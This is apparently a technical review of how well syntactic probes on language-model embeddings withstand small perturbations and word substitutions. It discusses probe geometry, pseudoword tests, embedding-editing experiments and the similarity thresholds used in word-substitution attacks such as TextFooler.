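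Random moves are much less effective. In 768 dimensions, the part of a random move that lies along w is typically 1/√768, or 3.6%, of its length. A random move therefore typically has to be about 28 units long to cover the 1 unit to the boundary, and half of all random directions lead away from it. A move that long would lower the cosine to about 0.34. Even a random move of 10 units, the length of x itself, would cross the boundary only about three times in a thousand. Goodfellow and his co-authors explain adversarial images with the same weighted sum, but they limit the change to each pixel instead of the total distance.

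An attacker who replaces words cannot choose δ freely, because each replacement produces one particular displacement. These displacements are unlikely to point in random directions. "Service" is more often a noun than "help" is, so replacing "help" with "service" probably moves the vector towards the noun side of the boundary. If the directions were random, picking the best of 100 replacements would raise the useful share from 3.6% to about 9%, and the move would still have to be 11 units long. How much harm a short move does therefore depends on how well the available replacements line up with w, which neither score measures.

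### How the structural probe uses distance

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe also relies on L2 distance, but it compares words within one sentence, and only after a linear transformation P. For words i and j with embeddings hᵢ and hⱼ, the squared distance

D(i, j) = ‖P(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

approximates the number of links between them in the dependency tree. Training adjusts P to reduce the average absolute difference between D(i, j) and the true number of links. To turn the distances into a tree, *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) describes using Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the shortest link to a word outside the tree. The result is the tree with the smallest total distance, called the minimum spanning tree.

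Raw distances between word vectors do not match distances in the tree because a model "does not encode syntax in isolation" (*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, 2020), so the transformation is necessary. Diego-Simón and colleagues checked this by also building trees from untransformed vectors. The probes recovered links far more accurately than the untransformed vectors did, except for very deeply embedded links, where they had no advantage.

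P stretches some directions, shrinks others and erases the rest. Imagine embeddings with three numbers and a P that triples the first, halves the second and drops the third:

| Number that changes by 1 | L2 distance between the embeddings | Distance after applying P |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1 | 0 |

Probes used in practice discard most directions in the embedding space. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses a structural probe that reduces each word's vector to 64 numbers. Applied to a 768-number embedding, such a probe discards at least 704 independent directions, and a perturbation confined to them does not change the predicted tree. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the remaining directions the "syntactic subspace". If P keeps 64 directions at their original scale,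 a random move retains about 29% of its length on average, while a move inside the subspace retains all of it.

The directions that a syntax probe ignores may hold other information. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted the same kind of probe to several types of linguistic structure. In text models, one probe recovered relations between nouns, such as "dog" being a kind of "mammal", and another recovered dependency trees. A replacement could therefore change the meaning a lot and the syntax very little, or the reverse, with the same L2 distance. However, Orhan and colleagues fitted the probes separately, so the probes' subspaces may overlap.

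A second probe identifies the root of the tree, which distances between words do not. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) gives its formula. The probe applies its own transformation to a word's vector and takes the squared length of the result as the word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. Making the vector 20% longer leaves its cosine similarity to the original at 1 but raises the predicted depth by 44%, for example from 2 to 2.88, which rounds to 3.

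### A near tie between two links

In a sentence with only three words, A, B and C, the minimum spanning tree consists of the two shortest links. The table gives a probe's squared distances before and after two moves of word C, both measured in the probe's space.

| | Original | Short move | Long move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B to C | 1.9 | 2.05 | 1.9 |
| A to C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
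| Links in the tree | AB and BC | AB and AC | AB and BC |
| Distance that C moved | | 0.08 | 1.56 |

The short move changes the tree because it raises BC from just below AC to just above it. If the original tree was correct, UUAS falls from 100% to 50%. The long move takes C about 19 times as far but leaves the tree unchanged, since AC was already the longest of the three distances. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that only the order of the distances matters for the tree.

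The choice between BC and AC is itself a linear classification. Word C is closer to B than to A if it lies on B's side of the plane halfway between them, and C's distance from that plane is

|D(A, C) − D(B, C)| / (2√D(A, B))

In the example this is 0.1/2 = 0.05. A probe that predicted the tree distances perfectly would have given 1 for BC and 2 for AC, which puts C ten times as far from the plane, at 0.5. The links most at risk are therefore those the probe only just gets right. A longer sentence also has more chances for a near tie. Twenty words form 190 pairs, of which only 19 are links in the tree.

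A new word can change the tree even if none of the existing vectors moves. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) applied the structural probe to GPT-2 as it processed "even though the band left the party went on". Up to "party", the probe linked "party" to "left", as if the band had left the party. GPT-2 cannot revise the vectors of earlier words, but the vector it produced for "went" lay between the vectors for "left" and "party", so the spanning tree dropped the link between them. This change was correct because "the party" is the subject of "went".

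### Distance and angle in the polar probe

The structural probe cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because each noun is one link from the verb in both sentences. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* introduces a polar probe that also uses angles. The probe learns a single transformation under which distance still indicates whether two words are linked, and the direction from one word to the other indicates the type of link, such as subject or object.

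Training pulls links of the same type into line and pushes links of different types towards right angles. Averaging the training links of each type gives a typical vector for that type. To classify a new link, the probe computes the link's cosine with each typical vector and picks the type with the largest absolute value. The sign of that cosine shows which of the two words is the head, the word the other depends on.

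The researchers tested how well the cosine between two links showed whether they were of the same type. The polar probe scored 95%, untransformed embeddings 80% and the structural probe 74%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Angles between links in the untransformed embeddings therefore carry some information about grammatical relations, possibly because words of the same class cluster together, and the structural probe's transformation loses part of it. The polar probe recovered links with the correct type and direction 70.2% of the time in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B.

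The polar probe applies cosine to the difference between two words' vectors in one sentence, after a learned transformation, while the cosine that measures perturbation size compares a whole sentence with its altered version. A change that barely affects the cosine between sentences can therefore change the probe's syntactic judgement. Suppose the typical subject link and the typical object link are at right angles, and a certain link is 41 degrees from "subject" and 49 degrees from "object". Linked words are about 1 unit apart in the probe's space, so moving one of them by 0.14 can turn the link 8 degrees towards "object", and the probe then classifies it as an object. If the word's own vector in that space has length 10, its cosine with its old position is 0.9999. UUAS would also stay the same, because the two words are still the same distance apart.

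### Are nearby embeddings equally good at grammar?

If closeness between embeddings implied shared grammatical information, two vectors for the same sentence should do equally well on grammatical tasks when they are close and differently when they are far apart. Nastase and Merlo (2025) tested this in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*. They represented each sentence in three ways: the average of its token vectors, the vector of a special marker at the start, and the vector of a randomly chosen token. They took these vectors from four models and trained a linear probe on each for 216 tasks covering morphology, syntax, meaning, discourse and reasoning. The table shows the average scores on the syntactic tasks.

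| Model | Cosine between average and marker | Score with average | Score with marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electra | Near 0 | 0.819 | 0.774 |
| DeBERTa | Near 0 | 0.795 | 0.622 |
| BERT | Low | 0.752 | 0.705 |
| RoBERTa | High | 0.723 | 0.435 |

Nastase and Merlo conclude that the geometry of the embedding space does not predict performance. Electra's two vectors perform similarly even though they are almost at right angles, while one of RoBERTa's does far worse than the other even though the two are close together. The random token also supports this conclusion, since its vector was close to the average in every model but scored only 0.615 in Electra.

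For example, a probe that uses only the third number in a vector gives opposite answers for (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1), even though their cosine is 0.98. It gives the same answer for (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1), which have a cosine of 0.01.

Two of the four models, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, are weaker evidence than they seem. Nastase and Merlo group DeBERTa with Electra, but DeBERTa's two syntactic scores differ by 0.17, about what one would expect if distance mattered. RoBERTa's high cosines may reflect anisotropy, since the study uses raw cosines without a baseline from unrelated sentences. Many of RoBERTa's marker scores are also close to 0.33. A probe that always gives the same answer would get this score on a balanced two-way task, if the measure is F1 averaged over the two answers. The probes may therefore have failed to learn from the marker, even if it contains the information.

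A second experiment tested whether a probe trained on one representation also worked on the others. Nastase and Merlo generated 4,004 English sentences with 14 patterns of noun, prepositional and verb phrases. A small network compressed each 768-number sentence vector to five numbers, then used them to pick out another sentence with the same pattern from among seven sentences with different patterns. For Electra, a network trained on averaged vectors also worked on the marker vectors, even though the two are nearly at right angles. The method failed on DeBERTa. The Electra result is stronger evidence than the similar scores, because it shows that the two representations share the directions that matter for the task.

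These experiments compare different representations of an unchanged sentence, so they are only indirect evidence about perturbations. In the 216 tasks, each representation also had its own probe, which could adapt to where that representation keeps its grammatical information, whereas a perturbed sentence goes through a probe or model that is already fixed. The results undermine the assumption that close vectors must support the same judgements, but they do not measure how often replacing a word changes a judgement. Nastase and Merlo found that L2 distance added nothing to the analysis.

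Cosine similarity can reflect grammar, though how much evidently depends on the layer. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, tested whether it could separate two uses of the ending "-er", as in "teacher" and "taller". Their clustering score is 0.5 at chance and 1 if pairs with the same use are always more similar than pairs with different uses. RoBERTa-large scored 0.893 in its best layer and 0.657 in its last. They selected the best layer using the correct answers, so 0.893 is an upper limit.

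### Editing the embeddings directly

A model does not necessarily use the boundary that a probe finds. Researchers have tested whether it does by moving embeddings in directions that change the probe's prediction and checking whether the model's output also changes.

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) edited BERT's vectors for ambiguous sentences. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing word could be "were", if she saw both of them falling, or "was", if a new clause begins at "the dog". They adjusted the vectors at one layer step by step until a probe's output matched the syntax tree for one of the two readings, then passed the edited vectors through the remaining layers.

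Edits made with probes for the distance between words changed BERT's predictions in the expected direction. Plural verbs became more likely when the edit favoured the plural reading, and the two readings had significantly different effects in layers 4 to 21. Edits made with depth probes had no consistent effect, although those probes also predicted the correct structure well. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, the edits produced the intended trees in the probe but hardly affected the answers. Moving an embedding can therefore change a probe's syntactic judgement while barely changing the model's behaviour.

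One explanation is that models store the same information more than once. If an embedding contains two copies of a sentence's structure, a probe might learn to use one copy while the model uses the other, and editing the probe's copy would not affect the model. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found evidence of this in BERT. They estimated that the first half of a word's embedding contained 2.2 units of information about the word's depth in the syntax tree and the second half 2.6, but the whole embedding contained only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves.

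Hiding a random part of the input at each training step forces a probe to use every copy of the syntactic information. Edits based on probes trained this way did change the question-answering model's answers. Editing towards the correct tree even improved its performance on questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the edits still shifted predicted probabilities by no more than 1%. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use syntax, though these two models may in fact not use it on these sentences.

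Eisape and colleagues obtained a similar result in GPT-2. Pushing its internal vectors towards one reading of "even though the band left the party" made the matching continuation more likely. They report the largest effect, in the second layer of the small version, as about eightfold on average, but also as 3 nats, which would be twentyfold. They describe the effects as small in absolute terms. Two of their three probe designs did not work, including the one based on distances between vectors.

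Rozner and Shain warn that some editing methods find apparent causal structure even in untrained models, where there should be none. They mainly criticise a method that searches directly for a direction that changes the output. Their objection applies less to these experiments, because the researchers trained the probes to predict syntax trees and tested the effect on the output afterwards.

The experiments show that direction matters, but they don't show that a short move is enough. The 2021 procedure had no penalty for distance and continued until the probe's error had failed to improve for 5,000 updates in a row. At its step size, 5,000 updates can change each number in a vector by up to about 0.5, so a BERT-large vector, which has 1,024 numbers, could move an L2 distance of about 16. An edit can also move a vector to places that no actual sentence reaches. A better test of smallness would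 be to look for the shortest edit that changes the output and compare its length with how far real word replacements move the vector.

### Are the boundaries overfitted?

La Malfa and colleagues hypothesize that the probes fail because word vectors become harder to distinguish in high-dimensional spaces, and because a probe can fit a boundary that suits its training sentences but fails on slight variations. The first claim needs qualifying, since high dimensionality makes the distances between random vectors similar without bringing the vectors close together. In 768 dimensions, nearly all pairs of random vectors of length one are between 1.36 and 1.46 apart, and a linear classifier can separate them easily.

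Overfitting is more plausible. The probes take the joined vectors of 20 words, which for BERT means 15,360 numbers. A linear function of that many numbers can reproduce almost any set of yes-or-no answers for up to 15,361 sentences. EWT, one of the six corpora, has 11,827 training sentences in the version that Diego-Simón and colleagues used, so a probe trained on it could memorise the answers without finding a general rule.

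Memorisation alone would not explain a probe that does well on new sentences and badly on altered ones, since a new sentence usually differs from every training sentence by far more than one word. A more specific form of the hypothesis, in which the probe has arbitrary weights on directions that barely vary in the training data, could explain it. Suppose the third number in every training embedding is zero. Ordinary training never adjusts the weight on that number, so the weight keeps its random starting value, say 4. New sentences from the same source also have a zero there, so the probe still does well on them. If an unusual replacement raises the number to 0.5, f(x) rises by 2, which flips the answer if f(x) was less than 2 below the threshold. Real embeddings would vary a little in these directions, but the same problem could arise.

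The existing results are only a loose test of this hypothesis. GloVe and Word2Vec give joined vectors of 6,000 numbers, compared with 15,360 for BERT and RoBERTa, and their UUAS fell less in the one-word test, as the hypothesis predicts. But root accuracy showed no such pattern, and the models differ in many other ways. UUAS also fell less with the ReLU probes than with the linear ones, which are less flexible. This is evidence against flexibility being the problem, but not against neglected directions, because both kinds of probe take the whole joined vector as input.

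Grammatical information also seems to need far fewer dimensions than the word vectors have. In Llama-2-7B, whose word vectors have 4,096 dimensions, the polar probe worked best with an output of 128 dimensions. If neglected directions cause the fragility, restricting a probe to a small subspace or penalising large weights during training should make it less fragile without lowering its scores on unaltered sentences. Adding a little noise to the training embeddings should help for the same reason.

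La Malfa and colleagues go further and question whether the models contain linguistic structures at all, suggesting that these structures emerge from fitting fixed sentences to their trees. The editing experiments are evidence against this stronger claim, at least for BERT. If the trees existed only in the probe, moving BERT's embeddings towards the plural reading should not have made "were" more likely.

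## Whether the model, the probe or the sentence is responsible

A probe may produce a different dependency tree for an altered sentence because the model's embedding lost the syntax, because the probe depended on the meaning of the old word, or because the new sentence really has a different structure, in which case the new tree could be right. La Malfa and colleagues designed their substitutions so that they could attribute a probe's errors to the embeddings. That inference is valid only if the altered sentences kept their structure and the probes respond to syntax alone.

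### Did the sentence keep its structure?

Some of the altered sentences clearly did not. La Malfa and colleagues list variants that greatly disturbed the parser's trees, with up to three words replaced from WordNet. Four of the replacements show what can go wrong:

| Original | Variant | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Environment Canada spokeswoman" | "surround Canada spokeswoman" | "Surround" is usually a verb |
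| "Drs. Ali work wonders" | "Drs. Ali oeuvre wonders" | A noun replaces the main verb |
| "close to the Hudson River" | "finis to the Hudson River" | A noun replaces an adjective |
| "had to do battle" | "had to do struggle" | "Struggle" now looks like the main verb, with "do" as its auxiliary |

The likely cause is that many English words can be more than one part of speech. "Work" can be a noun meaning an artist's output, for which "oeuvre" is a synonym, and "close" can be a noun meaning the end, for which "finis" is a synonym. The program apparently chose synonyms for the wrong sense. In "Drs. Ali oeuvre wonders", only "wonders" can be a verb. A probe that moved the root from "work" to "wonders" would be right, but the scoring would count this as an error.

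These are extreme cases, and on average the WordNet replacements hardly changed the parser's trees. But the average understates the problem, because the performance tests keep the most damaging of several variants of each sentence. If 5% of variants had a new structure, then with five variants per sentence, 23% of sentences would have at least one such variant, and the test would tend to select it. Even so, changed sentences are unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy. For them alone to lower root accuracy by 53 points, as in RoBERTa's last layer, about 14% of variants would need a new root, which is hard to reconcile with how little the trees changed on average.

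Replacing a word with another of the same class does not guarantee a grammatical sentence either. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) contrasts "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" with the ungrammatical "Andrea isn't responded by Irene". Both verbs are past participles, and a parser could assign both sentences the same tree. But "respond" takes no direct object, so it cannot form this kind of passive, and a model should treat the two sentences differently.

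Replacing a word can also change which parse tree makes sense. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) discusses the sentence "The man saw the woman with the telescope". "Telescope" can attach to "saw", if he looked through it, or to "woman", if she had it. If "dress" replaces "telescope", the grammar still allows both trees, but an annotator would almost certainly attach "dress" to "woman". If the original tree attached "telescope" to "saw", the replacement has changed the correct tree.

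### What an automatic parser can certify

La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee that a replacement preserves syntax. As a check, they parsed the original and altered sentences with Stanza and counted how many nodes they would have to add or delete to turn one syntax tree into the other. This distance is zero when the parser gives both sentences the same tree. It is zero for the variant "A trachea cubicle already knows it 's a windpipe cubicle", where "trachea" replaces "windpipe" and "cubicle" replaces "cell". The sentence is nonsense, but its structure seems intact.

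A parser can make the same mistake on the original and the variant, which gives a distance of zero between two wrong trees. And because it produces a tree for almost any string of words, a matching tree does not show that the variant is grammatical. A distance above zero is ambiguous too, because the parser returns one reading and people might choose another. For example, "surround" can be a noun, and on that reading "surround Canada spokeswoman" has the same structure as the original. Parsers are therefore useful for discarding obvious failures among thousands of variants, but they cannot confirm that the remaining variants are valid.

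It is safer to start with sentences whose structure is known by design. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* generates 1,000 sets of three questions from templates, such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The embedded subject ("him" or "he") should always be one link from the embedded verb. A parser then checked this intended structure in every question and found the same distance between the two words in all three versions for 98.8% of the sets.

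### Probes on invented words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested whether probes depend on word meaning. They took the test sentences from EWT, one of the six corpora that La Malfa and colleagues used, and replaced many of the words with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. Each pseudoword had the same detailed word class as the word it replaced, such as plural noun or third-person verb, and the correct tree stayed the same. They trained their probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions of the test sentences. A probe that responded only to syntax should have done equally well on each.

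The large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa were tested with Hewitt and Manning's structural probe and a "perceptron probe", which computes distances in the same way but is trained to recover the correct tree rather than the correct distances. With the perceptron probe, UUAS fell by 15.4 percentage points on average. All three models still did better than the baselines, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined context-free vectors with word positions.

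Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. They compared it with a "majority" baseline that ignores the words and uses the most common links for sentences of each length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour.

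Even good scores should be treated with caution because the baselines are strong. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if links have no direction or label, and some shapes are much more common than others. A probe that predicts only undirected links can therefore get many of them right from common sentence shapes alone. With a root, directions and 36 possible labels for each link, there are over a billion possible trees.

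Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use clues from word meaning, but they do not claim that the models lack syntax. They argue that a fair test of the models would require training the probes on pseudoword sentences too, but they did not have enough pseudowords for that.

The model could also be responsible for part of the drop. A pseudoword ending in "-s" might be a plural noun or a verb, and the model has to infer which from context. If it fails, the embedding lacks the word's class. Some pseudoword sentences may also have no single correct tree. If a pseudoword replaced "telescope" in the sentence about the man and the woman, nobody could tell which attachment was intended, but the scoring would still count only one as correct. The 15.4-point drop is good evidence that meaningful words help probes find the annotated tree, but it does not measure how much of that help comes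 from a fault in the probe.

### Surprising words, rare words and invented words

Diego-Simón and colleagues' finding that word predictability hardly affects structural probes seems to suggest the opposite. They measured how unexpected each word was by its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability that a language model gives the word in its context. In ordinary EWT sentences, the distance between linked words and their depth in the tree mattered much more than surprisal.

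The same factors mattered in 80,000 sentences that Diego-Simón and colleagues generated from a small vocabulary. They lengthened the link between subject and verb with adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", or nested clauses, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". Accuracy rose slightly when the head of the link had high surprisal and fell slightly when the dependent word did.

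The polar probe gave more wrong answers than right ones on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", where the subject is "keys" but "cabinet" is closer to the verb. It tended to link the verb to both nouns. It did worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the training data are part of the cause, because most links in them join neighbouring words. They also consider that the models may store syntax in a form that a linear probe distorts, or may not represent it fully.

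Replacing one word with another does not change the distance between words in the sentence, or their depth if the syntax tree stays the same. A syntax-preserving substitution therefore does not change the factors that affected these probes most. Diego-Simón and colleagues expect probes to generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to sentences with long or deep links.

This may be consistent with the pseudoword results. "Service" is surprising after "Can't anyone", but the model saw it many times in training and learned that it can be a noun or a verb, which it could not do for a pseudoword. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also replaced many words in a sentence at once, which removed clues from the surrounding words, whereas Diego-Simón and colleagues compared surprising and predictable links in otherwise normal sentences.

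Newer models also handle rare real words well. White and Arase tested this with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, so that only one is acceptable. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. They generated 67,000 pairs with common words and 67,000 with very rare words, which occur at most about once in six million words. Rare words made the sentences much less probable in every model, but the seven base models, with up to 72 billion parameters, were only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate on the rare-word pairs. Gemma-4-31B had the largest drop, from 78.6% to 76.0%.

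Rare words reduced accuracy most where the model had to know something about a particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive or whether a noun refers to a woman. They slightly raised accuracy on word forms, such as agreement between "these" and a plural noun. A rare replacement is therefore more likely to disturb a judgement about "lauded by most laymen" than one about "these dealerships".

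Models from 2026 can still mishandle invented words. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on adjectives such as "asleep", which English speakers avoid placing before a noun ("the asleep child"). Models including GPT-5.4 generally followed this restriction with familiar adjectives but did not extend it to invented ones. They may not have recognised that the invented adjectives belonged to this group, the same difficulty that a pseudoword creates for a probe.

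Vigneaux and colleagues found another way that vocabulary matters. For each of 42 grammatical relations, they measured, in bits, the variety of the words that serve as its head, counting similar words as partly the same. In BERT, after they accounted for the distance between the words, each additional bit of variety lowered the probe's share of recovered links by about 8 percentage points. Four other models showed a similar pattern. So a probe may work better for some words than others even if it is insensitive to how predictable a word is. However, they compared different relations, not the same sentence before and after a word was replaced.

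### From probes to behaviour

A probe's error matters less if the model still handles the sentence correctly. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters on BLiMP, a large set of English minimal pairs. They measured how well probes recovered the syntax trees of the acceptable sentences and how often each model preferred the acceptable sentence in a pair. Across the models, probe scores did not significantly predict this preference.

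They then checked whether the probe found the link that should decide each pair, such as the one between subject and verb in a test of agreement. This matched whether the model chose the right sentence only 40–60% of the time. If a probe finds a link in half the sentences, independently of the model's choice, the two will match 50% of the time. A probe that loses a link after a word replacement is therefore poor evidence that the model will now make a grammatical mistake.

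Karamolegkou and colleagues directly tested how small edits affect the behaviour of four instruction-tuned models from 2024, each with around 7 billion parameters. They took 40 ambiguous sentences, eight of them syntactically ambiguous, and made variants by swapping the subject and object or replacing a word with a synonym, a random word or a rhyme. They asked each model whether each sentence was ambiguous. On the syntactic set, accuracy was 52.5% for Gemma, 46.2% for Llama-3, 43.6% for Qwen-2.5 and 36.0% for Mistral. Always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 51%. Gemma gave that answer almost every time, so its judgement was very stable under edits only because it hardly depended on the sentence.

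These scores are weak evidence of lost syntax because the labels depend on both grammar and world knowledge. Karamolegkou and colleagues label "The man saw the woman with the dress" unambiguous because people don't use a dress to see, although they note that the sentence's structure allows "with the dress" to modify either "saw" or "the woman". A model that classifies the sentence as ambiguous is therefore right about the syntax but is marked wrong.

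The form of the question may also mask a model's ability. According to the commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), models without fine-tuning seem unable to answer whether a sentence is grammatical, even though their word probabilities distinguish good sentences from bad ones. Fine-tuning on a small set of general instructions appears to be enough to give them this ability. The commentary also reports that ChatGPT-4 judges conformity to standard grammar better than people do. The models in the ambiguity test were already instruction-tuned, so the form of the question can explain their errors only in part.

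Linear probes on the models' internal vectors did much better, identifying ambiguous sentences with at least 90% accuracy. However, this test used only 142 sentences, all variants of the one about the telescope, and the probes did best on the vectors of the last noun and the final punctuation mark. A probe could score highly there by learning that "telescope" and "binoculars" are things to look through and that "dress" and "book" are not. Probes on the vector of the first verb were 60–70% accurate. The models process text from left to right, so that vector cannot reflect a later noun, and something else, such as unequal numbers of the two labels, must account for the score. Testing the probes on other ambiguous sentences would show whether they had learned anything about ambiguity in general.

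### Is grammaticality still in the embedding?

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, provide better evidence about what embeddings retain. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting or deleting one to five tokens, or by shuffling five neighbouring ones. They then trained a linear probe on the last token's vector to tell the originals from the damaged copies. In six models with up to 9 billion parameters, this probe separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences in three English benchmarks better than the models' sentence probabilities did.

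The probe did worse than sentence probability when both sentences in a pair were grammatical but only one was plausible, which suggests that the probe responds more to grammar than to meaning. A probe trained only on English also worked to some extent in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, it scored a random acceptable Swedish sentence above a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for sentence probability. Such a probe can't depend much on particular English words, but it could still depend on meaning, because a multilingual model may represent similar meanings similarly across languages.

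Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler probe in 25 models, including Qwen3-14B. They subtracted the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

After the vectors were centred, the probe classified a sentence x as grammatical if θ·x was above zero. The direction θ worked across many kinds of grammatical error, and differences in plausibility and other properties could not fully explain the result. A control applied the same method to the word just before the error. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until "likes", so a probe at "dogs" should not be able to detect the error, and it did no better than chance.

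These results make it unlikely that the models lack any stable representation of grammar, but they are less informative about individual word replacements. Knowing whether a sentence is grammatical requires much less information than drawing its syntax tree, and neither study compared a sentence with a syntax-preserving variant of itself. The plausibility test comes closest, but it records only which of two sentences scores higher. If replacements raised the probe's score sharply in half the pairs and lowered it sharply in the other half, the accuracy would still be 50%.

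### Controls that would separate the causes

Three tests on the same altered sentences would narrow down the cause:

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers annotate the variant | They choose a different tree | The sentence changed |
| A new probe trains on altered sentences, using the same frozen model | It recovers the correct trees of new variants | The old probe was at fault |
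| The model chooses between verb forms before and after the replacement | It now prefers the wrong form | The model lost the structure or stopped using it |

More than one person should judge each variant. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) points out that native speakers do not always share the contrast that a benchmark's designers intended. It warns against using language models as judges instead, because they are the same kind of system as the models under test. A variant might then drop out of the test only because it confuses a model.

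Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had too small a vocabulary to train a new probe. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to produce enough text. The method shuffles the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of a large web corpus among positions with the same detailed word class, leaving words such as "the" and "of" in place. This removes most clues from meaning and needs no invented words. Contrary to the paper's claim, the method does not guarantee well-formed sentences, since it could put "responded" where "avoided" had been. Researchers would also need to match verbs by the objects they take.

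If the new probe also fails, the embedding may lack the information or hold it in a form the probe cannot use. With context-free embeddings, however, the vectors of unchanged words stay the same, so new errors on those words must come from the probe or from a change in the correct answer. La Malfa and colleagues' probes made such errors with GloVe.

Researchers could test whether a probe fails because of unfamiliar words or unusual combinations of familiar ones by replacing the same word once with a real word that is unusual in that context and once with a pseudoword. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) already has suitable pseudoword sentences, made by replacing exactly one noun, verb or adjective in each of 750 human-written sentences with a pseudoword of matching length and similar spelling patterns. If a probe fails only on the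 pseudoword version, the unusual combination is not the main problem.

Another option is to change the model's internal vectors and leave the sentence alone, as *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* does with its templates. It runs a model on a question containing "think", copies the vector at that verb, and inserts it in place of the vector for "expect" in "What did she expect him to eat?" A structural probe then measures distances between other words in the question. In 8 of 13 models, the two distances of interest moved in opposite directions, as the paper's theory predicts, whichever verb's vector replaced the other's. Swapping vectors between verbs that take the same kind of clause had no consistent effect, which suggests that the kind of clause mattered more than the verb's identity.

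The words and their order stay the same in this experiment, so a change in sentence structure cannot explain the shift in distance. The shift shows that the inserted vector affected the model's later representations, but not that the model uses those representations to choose words. Recording the model's next-word probabilities in the same runs would test that.

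## Similarity thresholds and the checks that can supplement them

Robustness tests rarely include controls like these. Most rely on a gate, a rule that accepts a substitution only if a similarity score passes a fixed threshold. The gate may compare the vectors of the old and new words, the vectors of the original and altered sentences, or both. An attack succeeds if it changes the model's output using only substitutions that pass, so the more lenient the gate, the less robust the model appears.

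### The gates in two early attacks

Alzantot and colleagues applied their similarity threshold to single words. Their attack takes a word's eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted GloVe vectors and discards any at an L2 distance greater than 0.5. It then uses a language model to select the four that best fit the context. The attack may change at most 20% of the words in a film review, or 25% in the shorter sentences of an entailment test.

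Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, added a similarity check for whole sentences. Their attack, TextFooler, takes up to 50 neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7 and keeps those of the same word class. It then puts each candidate into the sentence and compares the old and new versions using Universal Sentence Encoder vectors. Their cosine similarity must exceed a "preset" threshold, for which the paper gives no value.

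The thresholds in a paper can differ from those in its code. According to TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements published attacks, TextFooler's released code used a minimum word cosine of 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.7. For sentences, the code computed similarity as one minus the angle in radians and required at least 0.5, which allows an angle of up to about 29 degrees. For the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, a comment in TextAttack's code gives an L2 limit of 0.5, but the setting below the comment limits the "mse", which Morris and colleagues treat as the square of the L2 distance. The table converts each threshold to a cosine, assuming vectors of length one.

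| Gate | In the paper | In TextAttack's version |
|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues, words | L2 distance up to 0.5 (cosine 0.875) | Squared distance up to 0.5 (cosine 0.75) |
| TextFooler, words | Cosine of at least 0.7 | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
| TextFooler, sentences | No value | Angle up to 0.5 radians (cosine 0.878) |

The same confusion may affect TextFooler's published results. Jin and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.65 for attacks on BERT using film-review sentences. If that number was calculated with the same formula as the threshold, it corresponds to a cosine of 0.94.

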